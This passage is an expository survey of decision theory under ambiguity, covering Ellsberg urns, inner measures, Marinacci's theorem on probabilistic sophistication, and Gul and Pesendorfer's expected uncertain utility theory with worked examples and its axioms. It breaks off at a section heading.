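In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, red is the largest event inside "red or yellow" that has a known probability. Its probability, 1/3, is the *inner measure* of "red or yellow" and the lowest probability that "red or yellow" could have. Inner measures can be found this way when the events with known probabilities form a sigma-algebra, because the union of two known events inside E is then also a known event inside E.

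In the four-colour urn, "all but yellow" contains both "red or blue" and "red or green". Neither contains the other, and their union has no known probability, so there is no largest known event inside "all but yellow". One could still use 1/2, since both candidates have that probability, but this approach can discard information. Kopylov discusses a version in which the two overlapping pairs have 60 balls each instead of 50. At least 20 of the 100 balls must then be red, because two groups of 60 cannot have a smaller overlap. Red therefore has a probability of at least 0.2, yet the only known event inside red is the impossible event, which has probability 0.

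Acts raise a further problem. In the 60-ball version, suppose an act pays $10 on blue or yellow, $4 on red and nothing on green. There are two ways to describe what it guarantees:

- It pays at least $4 on "red or blue", which has probability 0.6.
- It pays at least $10 on "blue or yellow", which has probability 0.4.

Both descriptions are true, and which guarantee is better depends on the person's attitude to risk. The expected payoffs of the two guarantees are $2.40 and $4, but the act's expected payoff is at least $4.80 whatever the composition of the urn. No single act with a known distribution captures everything the person knows about this act. Gul and Pesendorfer avoid this problem because their ideal events do form a sigma-algebra. But some events with known probabilities may not count as ideal, such as heads in the drug example.

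Unknown overlaps also limit how far a person can divide a decision into parts. Amarante and Filiz's rule finds the worst case on an agreed event T and the worst case on Tᶜ separately, then averages them. This is correct for acts that are constant on T or on Tᶜ, but it fails in general. In the original four-colour urn, let T be "red or blue" and consider a bet on "red or green", which wins with probability 1/2 under every model. The rule would make this bet worthless, because the worst case on T is an urn with no red balls and the worst case on Tᶜ is an urn with no green ones. The two cases cannot both be true, since an urn with no red balls has 50 green ones.

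### Probabilities without a sigma-algebra

One response is to accept the weaker structure and derive probabilities on it. *Qualitative Probabilities on Lambda-Systems* (Jiankang Zhang, 1999) takes this approach and studies rankings of events by likelihood. A lambda-system has all the unions that additivity requires, because additivity concerns only events that do not overlap. Kopylov credits Zhang with the four-colour setting and the argument that events with known probabilities need not form an algebra.

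Zhang, and later Epstein and Zhang, also thought that the events passing their tests on preferences formed lambda-systems. Kopylov found that in general these events form only a weaker structure, which he named a *mosaic*. A mosaic contains S and the complement of each of its members, and if finitely many members partition S, the union of any two of them is also a member. A lambda-system contains the union of any two members that do not overlap, but a mosaic is sure to contain that union only if the rest of S can be divided into finitely many members.

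The difference arises because Zhang's test applies to both an event and its complement. Suppose that S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ partition S and all pass. Changing the common prize on S₁ and then on S₂ reverses no preference, so the union of S₁ and S₂ passes the first half of the test. Its complement passes the second half because S₃, …, Sₘ also pass, so the common prize can be changed on them one at a time. This second step would fail if the complement could not be divided into events that pass. Amarante and Filiz showed that this difference disappears under maxmin, given their assumptions about C, and that the events that pass either test then form a lambda-system.

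Savage derived numerical probabilities by dividing the state space into very small events. This is harder on a mosaic, because the intersection of a small event with a larger one may not belong to the mosaic. Kopylov therefore uses a stronger axiom about small events. For any finite list of events with known probabilities, the person must be able to divide S into pieces too unlikely to reverse a given strict preference, and the intersection of each piece with each event on the list must also have a known probability. A long series of coin tosses unrelated to the urn provides such pieces. In the original urn, for example, "red or blue, and three heads in a row" has probability 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, even though red has no known probability.

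Kopylov combines this axiom with Savage's other axioms, restricted to acts that depend on events in the mosaic, and derives a unique probability measure and expected utility for those acts. The axiom requires infinitely many events, so the urn alone does not satisfy it, but the urn and the coin together can. The proof does not need countable unions. Kopylov considers this an advantage because a sigma-algebra built from coin tosses includes events that may be too complicated for a decision maker to conceive of.

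### How many events can the models agree on?

Kopylov assumes a plentiful supply of events with known probabilities. Amarante asks when a set of models provides one. Suppose that C consists of finitely many models P₁, …, Pₙ and their mixtures, and that each model can split any event of positive probability into less likely parts. For each event E, write down the list of its probabilities,

(P₁(E), …, Pₙ(E)).

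By Lyapunov's convexity theorem, any weighted average of two such lists is the list for some event. The impossible event has the list (0, …, 0) and the certain event has (1, …, 1). So for every number β between 0 and 1, some event has the list (β, …, β), which means every model gives it probability β.

In the earlier example, a random number between 0 and 1 has two models, one uniform and one with density 3/2 below 1/3 and density 3/4 above it. The models agree on an event made up of half of each region. For example, the number is below 1/6 or between 1/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 under the first model and 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 under the second. The event "below 1/6 or above 2/3" also has probability 1/2 under both. But these two events overlap below 1/6, and the models give that overlap probabilities of 1/6 and 1/4. The agreed events therefore do not form a sigma-algebra, even though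 there is a rich supply of them.

An infinite set of models may agree on almost no events. Amarante's example starts with the uniform model and adds a sequence of tilted ones. The first has density 3/2 on the left half of the interval and 1/2 on the right half. Each of the next two tilts one half in the same way and leaves the other half uniform, and later models do this to individual quarters, eighths and so on. The first tilted model agrees with the uniform one only about events that take up the same share of both halves. For all the models to agree about an event, it must also take up the same share of every quarter, eighth and smaller division, which is possible only if its probability is 0 or 1. Yet none of these models differs from the uniform one by more than 1/4 on the probability of any event. The lack of agreement comes from the variety of the models, so it would remain even if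 all the tilts were much smaller.

Amarante shows that thin infinite sets of models avoid this problem. In a thin set, for every event of positive probability, there is a bet that wins or loses only if that event occurs, is not trivially zero, and has an expected value of zero under every model. All finite sets are thin.

### Marinacci's theorem

Even one agreed event can have large consequences. Marinacci (2002), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors*, asked whether a maxmin decision maker can be probabilistically sophisticated without maximising expected utility. Grant and Kajii (2005), in *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors*, state his result with these conditions:

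- The decision maker has maxmin preferences with a set C of measures.
- Every measure in C is *convex-ranged*, meaning that any event of positive probability contains smaller events with every fraction of its probability.
- At least one event A satisfies 0 < P(A) = Q(A) < 1 for all P and Q in C.

Under these conditions, she is probabilistically sophisticated if and only if she maximises expected utility, which means that C contains just one measure. The theorem also covers alpha-maxmin, except when α = 1/2. At α = 1/2, the values of a bet on an event and a bet on its complement add up to 1 whatever C is.

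Strzalecki (2011), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences*, gives an elementary proof for countably additive measures. Let q be the probability measure that a sophisticated person uses to turn acts into lotteries. She treats events with the same q-probability as interchangeable. So if C contains a measure p, it must also contain the measures that result from rearranging p among events with equal q-probability. Let q(A) = a, and assume that a is at most 1/2, replacing A with its complement if necessary. The proof then has three steps:

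1. If q(E) = a, then p(E) = p(A) for every p in C. Otherwise, exchanging E and A would give another measure in C that disagrees with p about A.
2. Let F and F′ be two events that do not overlap and have the same q-probability, less than a. Add to each the same outside event H, chosen to bring the total to a. By the first step, p(F ∪ H) = p(F′ ∪ H), so p(F) = p(F′).
3. Divide S into n events that each have q-probability 1/n. For large n, the second step implies that p also gives each of them 1/n. As n grows, p and q must agree on every event, so C contains only q.

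Strzalecki also explains that agreement on A is equivalent to the independence axiom for bets on A, meaning that if a person is indifferent between two such bets, she is still indifferent after mixing each of them half-and-half with a third bet on A. Someone who is sophisticated has to treat other events in the same way as A, so expected utility on A extends to all other events. Strzalecki extends the theorem to "variational" preferences, in which the person considers all measures but adds a penalty for the less plausible ones. Ghirardato and Marinacci (2001), in *Range convexity and ambiguity averse preferences*, report a related collapse to expected utility when theorists add a seemingly technical assumption about the range of a person's beliefs to the usual conditions for ambiguity aversion.

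The theorem depends on the third condition. Grant and Kajii describe a class of people who are sophisticated, have maxmin preferences and still make Allais's choices. One simple member of this class values an act at

0.1 × the utility of its worst outcome + 0.9 × its expected utility.

With the same utilities as before, the sure $5 in the Allais example is worth 1 to her, and the act with the $25 prize is worth 0.981. When tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, the values fall to 0.099 and 0.18, so her preference reverses. Her set C contains every mixture that gives weight 0.9 to her own probability measure and 0.1 to some other measure. The probability of heads in a fair coin toss therefore ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 across C, and her measures agree only on events that are practically certain or impossible.

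Marinacci regarded the third condition as mild, but Grant and Kajii object that it excludes a useful class of preferences. Whether the condition is mild depends on what C represents. If C lists the models that a person seriously considers, it should not include one that gives a 45 percent chance of heads to a coin she knows is fair, and the condition is mild. If C also reflects a special liking for certainty, as in this example, then differing probabilities within C do not show that she is unsure of the coin's probability.

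A fully sophisticated maxmin decision maker who accepts that a coin is fair cannot treat any event as ambiguous. Partial sophistication allows ambiguity, because a person can judge acts by their distributions when the acts depend only on agreed events, and treat other acts differently. A maxmin decision maker already does this, but all her measures coincide on the agreed events, so she maximises expected utility there and cannot make Allais's choices. Maxmin therefore cannot describe someone who makes Allais's choices when probabilities are known and Ellsberg's choices when they are unknown.

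### Acts with the same distribution under every model

In the smooth model, an event has a known probability if the second-order belief M puts all its weight on models that assign the event the same probability. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) wanted to separate the ambiguity a person perceives, which M describes, from her attitude to it, which the function φ describes. The 2002 working version mentions a manager who hears a different probability of success from each of several experts. M would describe how credible the manager finds each expert, and φ would describe the manager's caution about not knowing which expert is right.

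An act is unambiguous in this setting if M assigns probability 1 to a single distribution of its outcomes. Its expected utility is then a single number k. The smooth formula gives the act the value φ(k), the same as a sure payment with utility k. So φ doesn't affect the act's worth in money, and two people with the same M and u will put the same price on it even if only one of them dislikes ambiguity.

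Combining unambiguous acts can produce an ambiguous one. In the original four-colour urn, a $100 bet on "red or blue" and a $100 bet on "red or green" each win with probability 1/2. Together they pay $200 on red, $100 on blue or green, and nothing on yellow. If there are no red balls, the total is $100 for certain, but if there are 50, it is $200 or nothing with equal chances. The expected payoff is $100 however many balls are red, so a risk-neutral person's attitude to ambiguity does not matter. A risk-averse person's attitude does, because her expected utility falls as the number of red balls rises.

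Banks often use measures of risk other than expected utility. One is expected shortfall, which is roughly the average loss in a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, published in October 2026, allow for a wide range of such measures. In their model, a function g describes ambiguity aversion. It is increasing, concave and continuous, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The decision maker considers every second-order belief N that satisfies

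N(B) ≤ g(M(B)) for every set B of models.

For each qualifying belief N, the decision maker uses N to average the models into one and applies the chosen measure of risk to the act under that average. She then takes the worst result. If g(x) = x, only M itself qualifies, and she is neutral towards ambiguity. A higher g admits more beliefs and makes her more averse to ambiguity.

Van Oosten and Wang prove that the unambiguous events form a lambda-system, and that an act is unambiguous exactly when every event defined by its payoff belongs to that system. They also prove that the value of an unambiguous act is the measure of risk applied to its known distribution, whatever g is. This holds because g(0) = 0, which ensures that if M assigns zero weight to a set of models, so does every N that the decision maker considers. The act has the same distribution under all the remaining models, and therefore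 under any average of them.

They illustrate this with two assets. The distribution of returns on the first is known, while the average return on the second is uncertain. Under the model obtained by averaging over M, the two assets have the same distribution. Someone who is neutral towards ambiguity and wants the lowest expected shortfall divides her money equally between them. As she becomes more averse to ambiguity, she moves towards holding only the first asset.

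The theorem does not protect her if M is wrong. If the experimenter miscounted and the urn really holds 40 balls that are red or blue, all 51 models agree on the wrong probability. Van Oosten and Wang handle this kind of error with a separate adjustment that adds models that M excludes.

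## How does expected uncertain utility value an act?

In Gul and Pesendorfer's *Expected Uncertain Utility Theory*, a decision maker assigns probabilities to all ideal events and to no others. When an act depends on other events, she assigns each state the narrowest interval of outcomes that her probabilities allow. She then gives each interval a utility and averages the utilities.

Suppose a box holds 100 numbered tickets and someone draws one at random.

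- Tickets 1 to 20 each pay $30.
- Tickets 21 to 70 each pay either $10 or $60.
- Tickets 71 to 100 each pay $0, $40 or $90.

The decision maker knows nothing else about the prizes. For example, she has no idea how many of tickets 21 to 70 pay $60.

### The prior and the inner measure

A *prior* consists of a sigma-algebra of ideal events and a countably additive probability measure μ on it. Every ideal event of positive probability contains ideal events of every smaller probability. Under the theory's axioms, the sure-thing test for ideal events produces such a prior. In the example, any event about the number on the ticket is ideal, so "1 to 20" has probability 0.2. The event "the ticket pays $60" is not ideal.

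For an event A that is not ideal, she can still use the inner measure, which is now

ν(A) = max { μ(E) : E is ideal and E ⊆ A }.

Some ideal event always attains this maximum, because the union of a sequence of ideal events inside A is also an ideal event inside A. This largest event is the *core* of A, and it is unique apart from differences of probability zero.

The events "pays $10" and "pays $60" each have inner measure 0, because no ticket is sure to pay $10 and none is sure to pay $60. But the core of "pays $10 or $60" consists of tickets 21 to 70, so its inner measure is 0.5. Inner measures therefore don't add up the way probabilities do.

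The *outer measure* of A is 1 − ν(Aᶜ), the highest probability A could have. For "pays $60" it is 0.5, because the other 50 tickets certainly pay something else.

### The ideal split

The next step is to divide the state space according to how much she can say about the outcome. Grant, Liu and Yang (2024), in *A Comment on: "Expected Uncertain Utility"*, set out the procedure for an act f with finitely many outcomes. For any non-empty set J of those outcomes, let C(J) be the core of the event that f pays something in J. Begin with single outcomes, and let E(J) = C(J) when J has only one member. Then take pairs, triples and so on, each time removing what the smaller sets have already claimed:

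E(J) = C(J) minus every E(L) for which L is a smaller non-empty set inside J.

The resulting division is the *ideal split*. The ticket act has six possible prizes, which form 63 non-empty sets, but only three of these sets claim any tickets:

| Tickets | Probability | Possible prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0.2 | $30 |
| 21 to 70 | 0.5 | $10 or $60 |
| 71 to 100 | 0.3 | $0, $40 or $90 |

The set {$10, $30}, for example, claims nothing. Its core is tickets 1 to 20, and the set {$30} has already taken those.

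The parts of an ideal split do not overlap and together cover the whole state space, so their probabilities add up to 1. She can also calculate every inner measure she needs from these probabilities. For example, the inner measure of "pays at most $60" is the total probability of the parts in which every possible prize is at most $60, which is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

The 0.5 in the second row applies to the pair of prizes as a whole. She cannot divide it between them because she has no probabilities for events that would separate the tickets paying $10 from those paying $60.

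### The envelope and its utility

The envelope of f is a pair of acts, f₁ and f₂, that depend only on ideal events and satisfy f₁ ≤ f ≤ f₂ with probability 1. It is the narrowest such pair, meaning that any other bounds g₁ and g₂ of this kind satisfy g₁ ≤ f₁ and f₂ ≤ g₂ with probability 1. For an act with finitely many outcomes, f₁ is the lowest possible prize on each part of the ideal split, and f₂ is the highest. The envelope of the ticket act is [30, 30] on tickets 1 to 20, [10, 60] on tickets 21 to 70, and [0, 90] on tickets 71 to 100.

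An *interval utility* u(x, y) gives the utility of receiving something between x and y when she can say nothing more about it. It is continuous, and it rises when both ends of the interval rise. The value of the act is

V(f) = ∫ u(f₁, f₂) dμ.

Suppose that u(x, y) = 0.7x + 0.3y. The calculation for the ticket act is then:

| Tickets | Interval | Utility of the interval | Probability | Contribution |
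|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | [30, 30] | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 21 to 70 | [10, 60] | 7 + 18 = 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 71 to 100 | [0, 90] | 0 + 27 = 27 | 0.3 | 8.1 |

The total is 26.6. The lowest expected payoff is $11, if every ticket pays the least it could, and the highest is $63. Since this utility function is linear, weighting the lowest by 0.7 and the highest by 0.3 gives the same total.

If an act depends only on ideal events, the formula reduces to expected utility. The event that such an act pays a given prize is its own core, so the ideal split contains only single prizes and both bounds equal the act itself. Writing v(x) for u(x, x), the value becomes

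V(f) = ∫ v(f) dμ.

For example, suppose she learns that the odd tickets from 21 to 70 pay $10 and the even ones pay $60. Each prize now has probability 0.25, so these tickets contribute 2.5 + 15 = 17.5 instead of 12.5.

We can measure the interval utility u(x, y) by asking a person what sure payment z is exactly as good as getting x or y with no further information. Grant and colleagues set u(x, y) equal to v(z). With the utility function above, z is $25 for the prizes $10 and $60. Tickets 71 to 100 are each worth a sure $27. The ticket act is therefore exactly as good as a lottery that pays $30 with probability 0.2, $25 with probability 0.5 and $27 with probability 0.3.

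The formula also covers acts with infinitely many outcomes. The slides *Measurable Ambiguity* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2009) use a unit square as the state space. The decision maker thinks a point's horizontal position h is uniformly distributed, but she has no probabilities for its vertical position v. Apart from sets with zero area, only events that depend on h alone are ideal. Suppose an act pays 100 × h × v dollars. If h is 0.6, the payoff could be anything from $0 to $60, and in general the envelope is [0, 100h]. With the same utility function, the act's value is the integral of 30h from 0 to 1, which is 15.

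An envelope gives the range of an act's outcomes but not which events produce them, and this matters when someone holds two acts together. Suppose that on tickets 21 to 70, a second act pays $60 wherever the first pays $10, and $10 wherever the first pays $60. On these tickets, each act has the envelope [10, 60] and a utility of 25. Together they pay $70 on every one of these tickets, so their combined utility there is 70, not the 50 obtained by adding their separate utilities. An investor who uses this theory therefore has to add up her holdings before finding the envelope.

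### Diffuse events

An event D is *diffuse* if both D and its complement overlap every ideal event of positive probability. Neither D nor its complement can then contain such an event, so D has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. The prior therefore places no limits on D's probability. In the square, the event "v is below 1/2" is diffuse, but black in Ellsberg's urn is not, because its complement contains red, which has probability 1/3. Black has inner measure 0 and outer measure 2/3.

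Gul and Pesendorfer (2008), in a working paper also called *Measurable Ambiguity*, assume that a person is indifferent between betting on any two diffuse events because her probabilities don't distinguish the two. They describe this as the central hypothesis of the theory, and it allows u to depend only on the interval.

The theory therefore needs diffuse events to exist. They do when the state space is the interval from 0 to 1 and the ideal events are the Borel sets, which are the sets built from intervals by countable operations. Mathematicians have long known that this interval has subsets with inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. Such a subset and its complement both meet every Borel set of positive length.

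To prove that diffuse events exist for every prior, Gul and Pesendorfer assume the continuum hypothesis, which is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Under this hypothesis, a theorem from a 1967 book by Garrett Birkhoff implies that no countably additive probability measure on a state space the size of the real line can assign a probability to every subset while giving each single state probability 0. Every prior therefore leaves some events without a probability.

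The proof builds a diffuse event out of these. For any event A, removing the core of A and the core of its complement from the state space leaves a region in which neither A nor its complement contains an ideal event of positive probability. If this region has probability less than 1, Birkhoff's theorem supplies another event without a probability in the rest of the space. Joining that event to the part of A inside the region gives a new event with a larger region. Gul and Pesendorfer show that some event has the largest possible region. That region must have probability 1, since otherwise the same step would enlarge it, and the part of the event inside it is diffuse. Repeating the construction inside a diffuse event divides the state space into any finite number of diffuse events.

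The continuum hypothesis matters less for applications than this suggests, because one can identify diffuse events in the square directly, without any special assumption. The hypothesis excludes a prior that assigns a probability to every subset of the state space. The standard axioms of set theory are not known to rule out such a prior by themselves. With such a prior, every event would be ideal and the theory would be the same as Savage's.

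### Why the $40 prize does not matter

The calculation of 26.6 doesn't use the $40 prize, so raising the prize to $89 or lowering it to $1 would leave the value unchanged. This follows from the indifference between diffuse events, together with the assumption that improving an act's outcomes never makes the act worse.

Suppose three diffuse events, D₁, D₂ and D₃, divide up the state space, and an act pays $0 on D₁, $40 on D₂ and $90 on D₃. Raising the $40 to $90 gives an act that pays $90 everywhere except on D₁, and lowering it to $0 gives an act that pays $90 only on D₃. Both new acts are bets that pay $90 on a diffuse event and nothing otherwise, so the decision maker is indifferent between them. The original act is no better than the first and no worse than the second, so she must be indifferent among all three. The same reasoning applies within tickets 71 to 100.

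One argument for this result is that anyone who gives the $40 some weight must think D₂ has some minimum likelihood, and by assumption she has no basis for thinking so. But the consequences are hard to accept. Suppose someone offers to raise the prize on D₂ from $0 to $90 if she pays one cent whatever happens. The interval of possible outcomes moves from [0, 90] to [−0.01, 89.99]. Both ends are lower, so she refuses, even though, for all she knows, D₂ is almost certain to occur.

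In the square, "v is below 0.01" and "v is below 0.99" are both diffuse, so a decision maker who follows the theory is indifferent between betting on one and betting on the other, even though the second event contains the first. Few people know so little about a situation that they would value these bets equally. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves describe an urn known only to contain n balls, with n possible colours, and they expect the value of a bet to depend on how many colours it covers. To represent this in the theory, a modeller has to give the urn's events inner measures that rise with the number of colours, rather than treat each colour as a diffuse event.

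Gul and Pesendorfer (2019), in *Calibrated Uncertainty*, offer a more general way of measuring events that avoids the problem. In their example of the square, the lower bound for an event B is

π(B) = max { area(E) + ½ · area(B \ E) : E is ideal and E ⊆ B }.

The lower bound, π(B), counts the ideal part of B in full and the rest at half its area, whereas the inner measure ignores the rest. The upper bound is 1 − π(Bᶜ). For the bottom-left quarter of the square, the inner and outer measures are 0 and 1/2, while the new bounds are 1/8 and 3/8. The event "v is below 0.01" now has bounds of 0.005 and 0.505, and "v is below 0.99" has bounds of 0.495 and 0.995, so the larger event is the better one to bet on. This approach requires the modeller to specify a second measure in addition to the prior. *Expected Balanced Uncertain Utility* offers a different remedy, which keeps the whole set of possible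 outcomes in the envelope so that the $40 can count.

### Bets with two prizes

Middle prizes are not an issue when an act has only two outcomes. Suppose a bet pays a good prize on A and a bad prize otherwise. Set the utility of the good prize at 1 and that of the bad prize at 0, and let t be the utility of getting one or the other with no further information. The ideal split has at most three parts:

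- the core of A, where she wins for sure, with probability ν(A);
- the core of Aᶜ, where she loses for sure, with probability ν(Aᶜ);
- everything else, with probability 1 − ν(A) − ν(Aᶜ).

The value of the bet is therefore

V(A) = ν(A) + t · [1 − ν(A) − ν(Aᶜ)].

The amount in brackets is the probability that she cannot assign either to A or to its complement, and Gul and Pesendorfer use it to measure how ambiguous A is. It is 0 for an ideal event, so the bet is worth μ(A) whatever t is. For a diffuse event it is 1, and the bet is worth t. The bet's value also equals (1 − t) times the inner measure of A plus t times its outer measure.

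For the four bets on Ellsberg's urn, the rule gives:

| Bet | Sure to win | Unassigned | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 2t/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 + 2t/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Any t below 1/2 produces the usual choices. With t = 1/4, the values equal those of alpha-maxmin with α = 3/4 and the widest set of measures.

Two people with the same prior can rank bets differently. Suppose A has inner measure 0.2 and outer measure 0.6, while B is an ideal event with probability 0.3. The bet on A is worth 0.2 + 0.4t, so someone with t above 1/4 prefers it, and someone with t below 1/4 prefers the bet on B. If B had a probability of only 0.15, everyone with this prior would prefer the bet on A. Gul and Pesendorfer build their 2019 model on comparisons like this last one, which hold for every t. In that model, A is at least as likely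 as B when both its lower and its upper bound are at least as high as B's. To identify these comparisons from choices, an observer has to see the bets of many people with the same information but different attitudes to ambiguity.

### Fitting a finite urn into the theory

The theory requires a state space as large as the real line, but Ellsberg's urn has only three colours, so Gul and Pesendorfer map each state to a colour. In the square, for example, the ball could be red when h is at most 1/3. When h is greater than 1/3, it could be black if v is below 1/2 and yellow otherwise. Red is then an ideal event with probability 1/3, and black has inner measure 0 and outer measure 2/3, as it should. The point's position, which has no physical meaning, only supplies enough events for the theory's assumptions to hold.

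Their slides state a general result, that every prior "rationalizes" every urn experiment. An urn experiment consists of a finite set of colours and a lambda-system of events with announced probabilities, where every other event could have more than one probability. Rationalizing an experiment requires only that the announced events belong to a collection within which the decision maker is probabilistically sophisticated, and that no such collection contains them together with any other event from the urn. The announced events need not be ideal, and in the four-colour urn they cannot all be, since red would then be ideal too.

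This makes a difference to the value of bets. Suppose "red or green" is not ideal. Let a be its inner measure and b the inner measure of its complement, "blue or yellow", so that a + b is less than 1. By the two-prize rule, the two bets are together worth

a + b + 2t(1 − a − b).

This equals 1 only if t = 1/2, and is less than 1 if t is smaller. A person with t below 1/2 must therefore value at least one of the two bets below a bet on a fair coin, although the experimenter has told her that each wins with probability 1/2. Someone who believes the announcement would value all of them at 1/2. The theory can accommodate the four-colour urn, but unless t is 1/2 it cannot treat all the announced probabilities like those of ideal events.

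### Belief functions and the theory's origins

Before expected uncertain utility theory, Arthur Dempster (1967) and Glenn Shafer (1976) introduced the idea of attaching probability to a set of outcomes without dividing it among the members. They used it to represent incomplete evidence. Their approach gives each set of outcomes Y two numbers. The *belief* in Y is the total probability attached to sets that lie entirely inside Y, and the *plausibility* of Y is the total probability attached to sets with at least one member in Y.

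For the ticket act, if Y is "at least $50", the belief is 0 because none of the three rows of the ideal split guarantees a prize this large. Tickets 21 to 70 might pay $60 and tickets 71 to 100 might pay $90, so the plausibility is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The belief and plausibility are the inner and outer measures of the event that the act pays at least $50. Gul and Pesendorfer note that inner measures are a special case of belief functions. The lower bound in their 2019 model is also a belief function, but it need not be an inner measure.

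Jean-Yves Jaffray turned this way of representing evidence into a theory of choice. Jaffray and Wakker say that belief functions suit situations in which only part of the information has probabilities, such as imprecise samples and incomplete databases. The box of tickets is like a database of 100 payments in which 50 entries can be read only as "10 or 60". According to a review of Jaffray's *Linear utility theory for belief functions* (1989), a belief function can be interpreted as a lower probability, which is the lowest value that any probability measure consistent with the data gives to each event.

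Gul and Pesendorfer credit a 1983 work by Jaffray with the formula for valuing intervals. They describe its reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A weighted average of two belief functions is also a belief function, just as a weighted average of two lotteries is a lottery. The axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive expected utility for lotteries can therefore apply to belief functions, and they yield a value that is linear in these averages.
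2. Every belief function on a finite set of prizes corresponds to a unique probability distribution over sets of prizes. To find the weight on {10, 60}, for example, take the belief in the pair and subtract the beliefs in each prize alone, which gives 0.5 − 0 − 0. Larger sets require more terms.
3. A linear value for belief functions is therefore an expected utility for lotteries whose prizes are sets.
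4. Two sets with the same best and worst members are equally good, so the utility of a set depends only on those two prizes.

Jaffray assumed the last step, while Gul and Pesendorfer derive it from the decision maker's indifference between diffuse events. Jaffray also took belief functions as given and had the decision maker choose among them. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model she chooses among acts, and an observer infers from her choices which events have probabilities and what those probabilities are.

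Gul and Pesendorfer's 2008 working paper contains most of the theory under different names. A *semiprobability* is a capacity that gives every event the same weight as some unambiguous event inside it, and that meets two further conditions similar to those for an inner measure. A *bilottery* is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where each pair stands for a prize between x and y. The bilottery for the ticket act gives probability 0.2 to (30, 30), 0.5 to (10, 60) and 0.3 to (0, 90). Their 2009 slides use the terms "prior" and "envelope".

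The working paper also relates the semiprobability to two earlier proposals. Zhang (2002) gave axioms for Choquet expected utility with inner measures as the capacity, and Ehud Lehrer (2006) developed a method of integration for probabilities defined on only some events. If the capacity is a pure inner measure, a bet on a diffuse event is worth nothing, which corresponds to t = 0. Gul and Pesendorfer separate u from the measure of events, which allows t to take other values and to vary with the two prizes.

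The 2008 paper proves that every bilottery is the bilottery of some act. An economist can therefore begin with probabilities of intervals and leave out the states, much as models in finance often begin with a distribution of returns. Suppose the decision maker learns that at least 20 of tickets 21 to 70 pay $10 and at least 20 pay $60. She doesn't know which tickets these are, so no event about ticket numbers captures this information. A bilottery captures it by dividing the 0.5 probability of tickets 21 to 70 into 0.2 on (10, 10), 0.2 on (60, 60) and 0.1 on (10, 60). These tickets now contribute 2 + 12 + 2.5 = 16.5, up from 12.5, which raises the value of the whole act from 26.6 to 30.6.

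## Which axioms give expected uncertain utility?

An observer can see a person's choices, but not her prior or her interval utility. A representation theorem connects the two by listing conditions on choices, called axioms, that hold exactly when the person behaves as if she used a given formula. Savage proved such a theorem for expected utility, and *Expected Uncertain Utility Theory* adapts his axioms so that they require probabilities only for ideal events.

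Prizes are amounts of money between a lowest prize l and a highest prize m. In the table, E and E′ are any ideal events, D and D′ are any diffuse events, and an ideal act is an act that has finitely many outcomes and depends only on ideal events. The wording follows Grant and colleagues' restatement of the 2014 axioms. The last column gives Savage's nearest axiom, numbered as in *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020).

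| Axiom | Statement | Savage |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | ≽ is complete and transitive. | P1 |
| A2 | If f > g in every state, then f ≻ g. | P5 |
| A3 | (yDx)Ex ∼ (yD′x)Ex. | none |
| A4 | For all prizes x < y and x′ < y′: if yEx ≽ yE′x, then also y′Ex′ ≽ y′E′x′. | P4 |
| A5 | If f and g are ideal acts and f ≻ g, then the state space has a partition into ideal events E₁, …, Eₙ such that lEᵢf ≻ mEᵢg for every i. | P6 |
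| A6 | Suppose g ≽ fₙ ≽ h for every n. Then g ≽ f ≽ h if (i) the fₙ are ideal acts that converge to f in each state, or (ii) the fₙ are any acts that converge to f uniformly. | P7 |

Under A1, she can compare any two acts, and her rankings are never circular. Under A2, she prefers one act to another if it pays more in every state. A2 implies Savage's P5, which requires only that she prefer some outcome to another.

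Under A4, the prizes at stake do not affect which of two ideal events she would rather bet on. Savage required this for all events, but A4 does not require it for ambiguous ones. In the earlier example, A has inner measure 0.2 and outer measure 0.6, and B is an ideal event with probability 0.3. She prefers to bet on A when t, the utility of an unresolved bet, is above 1/4. Since t can vary with the prizes, she may bet on A when $10 is at stake but on B when $10,000 is.

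A5 requires ideal events to be finely divisible. If a decision maker prefers f to g, she can divide the state space into ideal events so unlikely that she would still prefer f if, on any one of them, f were changed to give the worst prize and g to give the best. For example, suppose f wins a prize with probability 0.51 and g wins it with probability 0.50. Eight tosses of a fair coin divide the state space into 256 events, each with a probability of about 0.0039. Changing f and g on one of these events lowers f's chance of winning and raises g's by at most 0.0039 each. The gap of 0.01 shrinks by at most about 0.0078, so she still prefers f.

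A6 requires rankings to be preserved in the limit. Part (i) covers only ideal acts and needs only state-by-state convergence of fₙ to f. Part (ii) covers all acts, provided the largest gap between fₙ and f across all states shrinks to zero. As a result of A6, the prior is countably additive. Suppose someone thinks that a whole number has been picked and gives each number probability 0. She is then certain that the number is above 10, above 1,000 and so on, so she values a bet on any of these events as much as the prize. But in every state the bets eventually lose, so in the limit they pay nothing, and A6 would require her to value getting nothing as much as the prize. Savage did not exclude such beliefs. As Abdellaoui and Wakker point out, his theorem treats every set of states as an event, which makes countable additivity impossible.

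Two of Savage's axioms are missing from the table. P2, the sure-thing principle, now defines ideal events. P3, which says that a better prize on an event that matters makes a better act, follows from the other axioms when the event is ideal. Suppose that a bet on an ideal event E is no better than getting its losing prize for certain. If we take E′ in A4 to be the impossible event, the same must be true for every pair of prizes, including l and m. Because E is ideal, replacing l with m on E then makes no difference, regardless of what the act pays elsewhere, so E does not matter.

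This argument works for sure prizes on ideal events. It does not cover diffuse bets, meaning bets on diffuse events.

### The interchangeability of diffuse events

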